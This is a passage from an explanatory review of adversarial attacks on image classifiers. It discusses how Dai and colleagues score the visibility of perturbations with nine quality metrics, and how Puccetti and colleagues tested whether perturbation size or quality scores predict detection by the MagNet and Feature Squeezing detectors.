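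Dai and colleagues compare attacks using nine scores because they consider no single score perfect. Six are full-reference scores: PSNR, MS-SSIM, LPIPS, DISTS, TOPIQ and LF, which measures distortion at low frequencies. NIQE and CLIP-IQA are no-reference scores, and FID is distributional. The table shows some results for seven existing attacks, all with the same L∞ limit of 16 levels. The success rate is an average over eight classifiers, including the one used to craft the images.

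| Attack | Success rate | PSNR | LPIPS | NIQE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32% | 28.6 | 0.155 | 8.3 | 41 |
| MI-FGSM | 43% | 26.9 | 0.289 | 13.1 | 60 |
| MDCSMI | 47% | 25.6 | 0.343 | 23.7 | 73 |
| DIM | 57% | 26.9 | 0.296 | 10.3 | 76 |
| GRA | 75% | 26.6 | 0.262 | 7.9 | 97 |
| MDCSMEF | 81% | 28.1 | 0.214 | 7.1 | 112 |
| OPS | 96% | 26.2 | 0.293 | 6.8 | 143 |

The attacks have the same L∞ limit, but their LPIPS ranges from 0.155 to 0.343. PGD and MDCSMEF also have almost the same PSNR, with a gap that corresponds to about 6% in L2, but MDCSMEF succeeds two and a half times as often.

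Several of the nine scores are largely redundant. MS-SSIM and LF rank the seven attacks in the same order, and both have a rank correlation of 0.89 with PSNR. NIQE and FID rank the attacks in almost opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.75, and OPS has the best NIQE but the worst FID.

FID also ranks the attacks in the same order as their success rates. One likely reason is that FID uses features from Inception v3, one of the attacked classifiers. An attack that changes Inception v3's output tends to change the features that produce it, so FID may partly measure how well an attack works instead of how the images look. With only seven attacks, the match doesn't prove this, and stronger attacks may also leave more consistent patterns that FID detects.

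The modification by Dai and colleagues, described in the previous section, improved 62 of the 63 combinations of attack and score, all except FID for PGD. PSNR rose for all seven attacks, which means the mean squared error fell, by roughly 10% to 45%. Other full-reference scores normally improve too when noise of a similar kind gets weaker, so the 62 improvements aren't separate pieces of evidence.

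A simple formula shows how much agreement is worth. If k scores have equally large errors and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, their average is as reliable as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent scores. Six scores with r = 0.8 are worth only 1.2 independent ones, while three with r = 0.2 are worth 2.1. The values of r here are illustrations, because estimating them requires human ratings. Dai and colleagues didn't collect any, and they acknowledge that studies with people are the natural next step.

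Reporting nine scores still makes it harder to publish only the favourable ones, and it exposes disagreements between them. When Dai and colleagues replaced their penalty on the largest change with one on the total change, NIQE improved from 10.4 to 7.7, but LPIPS worsened from 0.198 to 0.241. With NIQE alone, the second version would have looked better. Dai and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty separately for each attack. If they used the same images and scores to make that choice, the reported improvements are probably slightly too large.

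More usefully, they vary the limit from 2 to 32 levels and compare attacks at the same success rate. With a limit of 16 levels, PGD's images look less altered than those from stronger attacks, but PGD succeeds on only 32% of the images. The stronger attacks reach 32% with smaller limits, and their images then score better than PGD's. Matching success rates corrects for differences in attack strength, but the comparison still depends on the scores to measure visibility.

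### Equal distance, different detectability

A detector is a program that tries to spot attacked images before they reach the classifier. Puccetti and colleagues tested whether a perturbation's size determines if a detector will find it. They applied ten attacks with 222 combinations of settings to the first 100 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. After removing originals that the classifier got wrong and attacks that failed, they had 18,062 images.

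The tests used two detectors, MagNet and Feature Squeezing. MagNet reconstructs each image with a network trained on clean images and flags the image if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. Feature Squeezing simplifies the image and flags it if the classifier's output changes too much. Both therefore respond to a perturbation's size and also to its pattern or its effect on the classifier.

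Two of the images had almost the same distances on every Lp measure. One came from DeepFool, with an L2 distance of 10.717, and the other from BIM, a repeated version of FGSM, with 10.728. Both detectors flagged the BIM image and neither flagged the DeepFool one. In a second pair, both images had an L2 distance of 33.87, and again both detectors flagged only one of them.

These examples show that L2 doesn't determine detection, but the changes in them are visible. For images of this size, an L2 distance of 10.7 gives a PSNR of about 14 decibels, or a typical change of 49 levels per value. The second pair has a PSNR of about 4 decibels, which is worse than the 7.8 decibels expected between two images of independent random values.

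Puccetti and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision rules, to test whether several measures together could predict detection. With all four Lp distances, it was right about 91% of the time. With eight image-quality scores instead, it was right 93.6% of the time for MagNet and 94.9% for Feature Squeezing. Adding the Lp distances to the quality scores barely changed the results, which were 93.7% and 94.7%.

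The 94% accuracy should be compared with a baseline. The later study gives the number of images and the detection rate for each attack, and the image counts for these ten attacks add up to the same 18,062. Based on those figures, always predicting "undetected" would be right about 69% of the time for MagNet and 73% for Feature Squeezing. Predicting from the attack's name alone would be right about 84% and 89% of the time. So the measures add information, but most of the accuracy is available without them.

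The way Puccetti and colleagues split the data may also have helped. They used 66% of the images for training and the rest for testing. The 18,062 images come from at most 100 photographs, so each photograph has more than 180 altered versions on average. If they split the images at random, nearly identical versions of a photograph appeared in both sets.

They also ran a harder test, training the forest on nine attacks and testing it on the tenth. The table shows the results for MagNet. The last column is the accuracy of always predicting "undetected", calculated from the later detection rates.

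| Attack left out | Detected by MagNet | Forest is right | Always "undetected" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 63.0% | 100% | 37.0% |
| PGD | 99.0% | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| HopSkipJump | 23.0% | 94.2% | 77.0% |
| Elastic Net | 10.0% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| Boundary Attack | 21.2% | 87.4% | 78.8% |
| ZOO | 5.6% | 78.0% | 94.4% |
| NewtonFool | 8.2% | 75.9% | 91.8% |
| DeepFool | 3.1% | 66.2% | 96.9% |
| FGSM | 5.7% | 64.0% | 94.3% |
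| Carlini-Wagner | 72.5% | 40.4% | 27.5% |

The forest predicted some unfamiliar attacks very well, probably because the training set contained a similar attack. PGD, for example, works much like BIM. But the forest did worse than the constant answer on four attacks, and on Carlini-Wagner it was wrong more often than right. Puccetti and colleagues nevertheless took the good results as a sign that researchers could group similar attacks and test a defence on one from each group.

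In a 2024 follow-up, *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli tested that idea and found that it didn't work. They used 12 attacks and added a second classifier, ResNet50. They trained a prediction program on one attack at a time and tested it on each of the others. This is much harder than making predictions for new images from a familiar mixture of attacks, or even for an unfamiliar attack after training on nine others.

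The follow-up also replaced accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing, even when the guess is always the more common answer. For the original classifier, only 8 of the 132 combinations of training and test attack exceeded 0.3. The highest coefficients, 0.70 and 0.64, came from training on one of two closely related attacks, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, and testing on the other.

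Even these relationships depended on the classifier. For ResNet50, the same two coefficients fell to 0.23 and 0.41. BIM and FGSM hardly predicted each other for the first classifier, with coefficients of 0.12 and 0.004, but those coefficients rose to 0.60 and 0.50 for ResNet50.

Puccetti and colleagues also tried to predict whether an attack would fool the classifier. Their predictions scored very well, but so would predicting success every time, because most of the attacks succeeded on at least 88% of the images. Grouping the attacks using only their distances and scores put some related attacks together, but the groups differed between the two classifiers. The researchers conclude that leaving out attacks can make tests of a defence unreliable.

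The two studies are compatible. A set of measures can help predict detection among images like those in the training set because the measures partly identify the attack and its settings. The same measurements can mean something different for another attack or classifier, so the prediction doesn't generalize.

Neither study includes camera noise, so their results don't show how a detector would treat a misclassified camera frame at the same distance as an attacked one. An experimenter would have to run the detector on both, and on correctly classified frames. The follow-up set MagNet and Feature Squeezing to flag about 2% of clean images. If a detector flags many more of the correctly classified camera frames than that, it is probably reacting to the camera, and its results can't separate natural errors from crafted ones.
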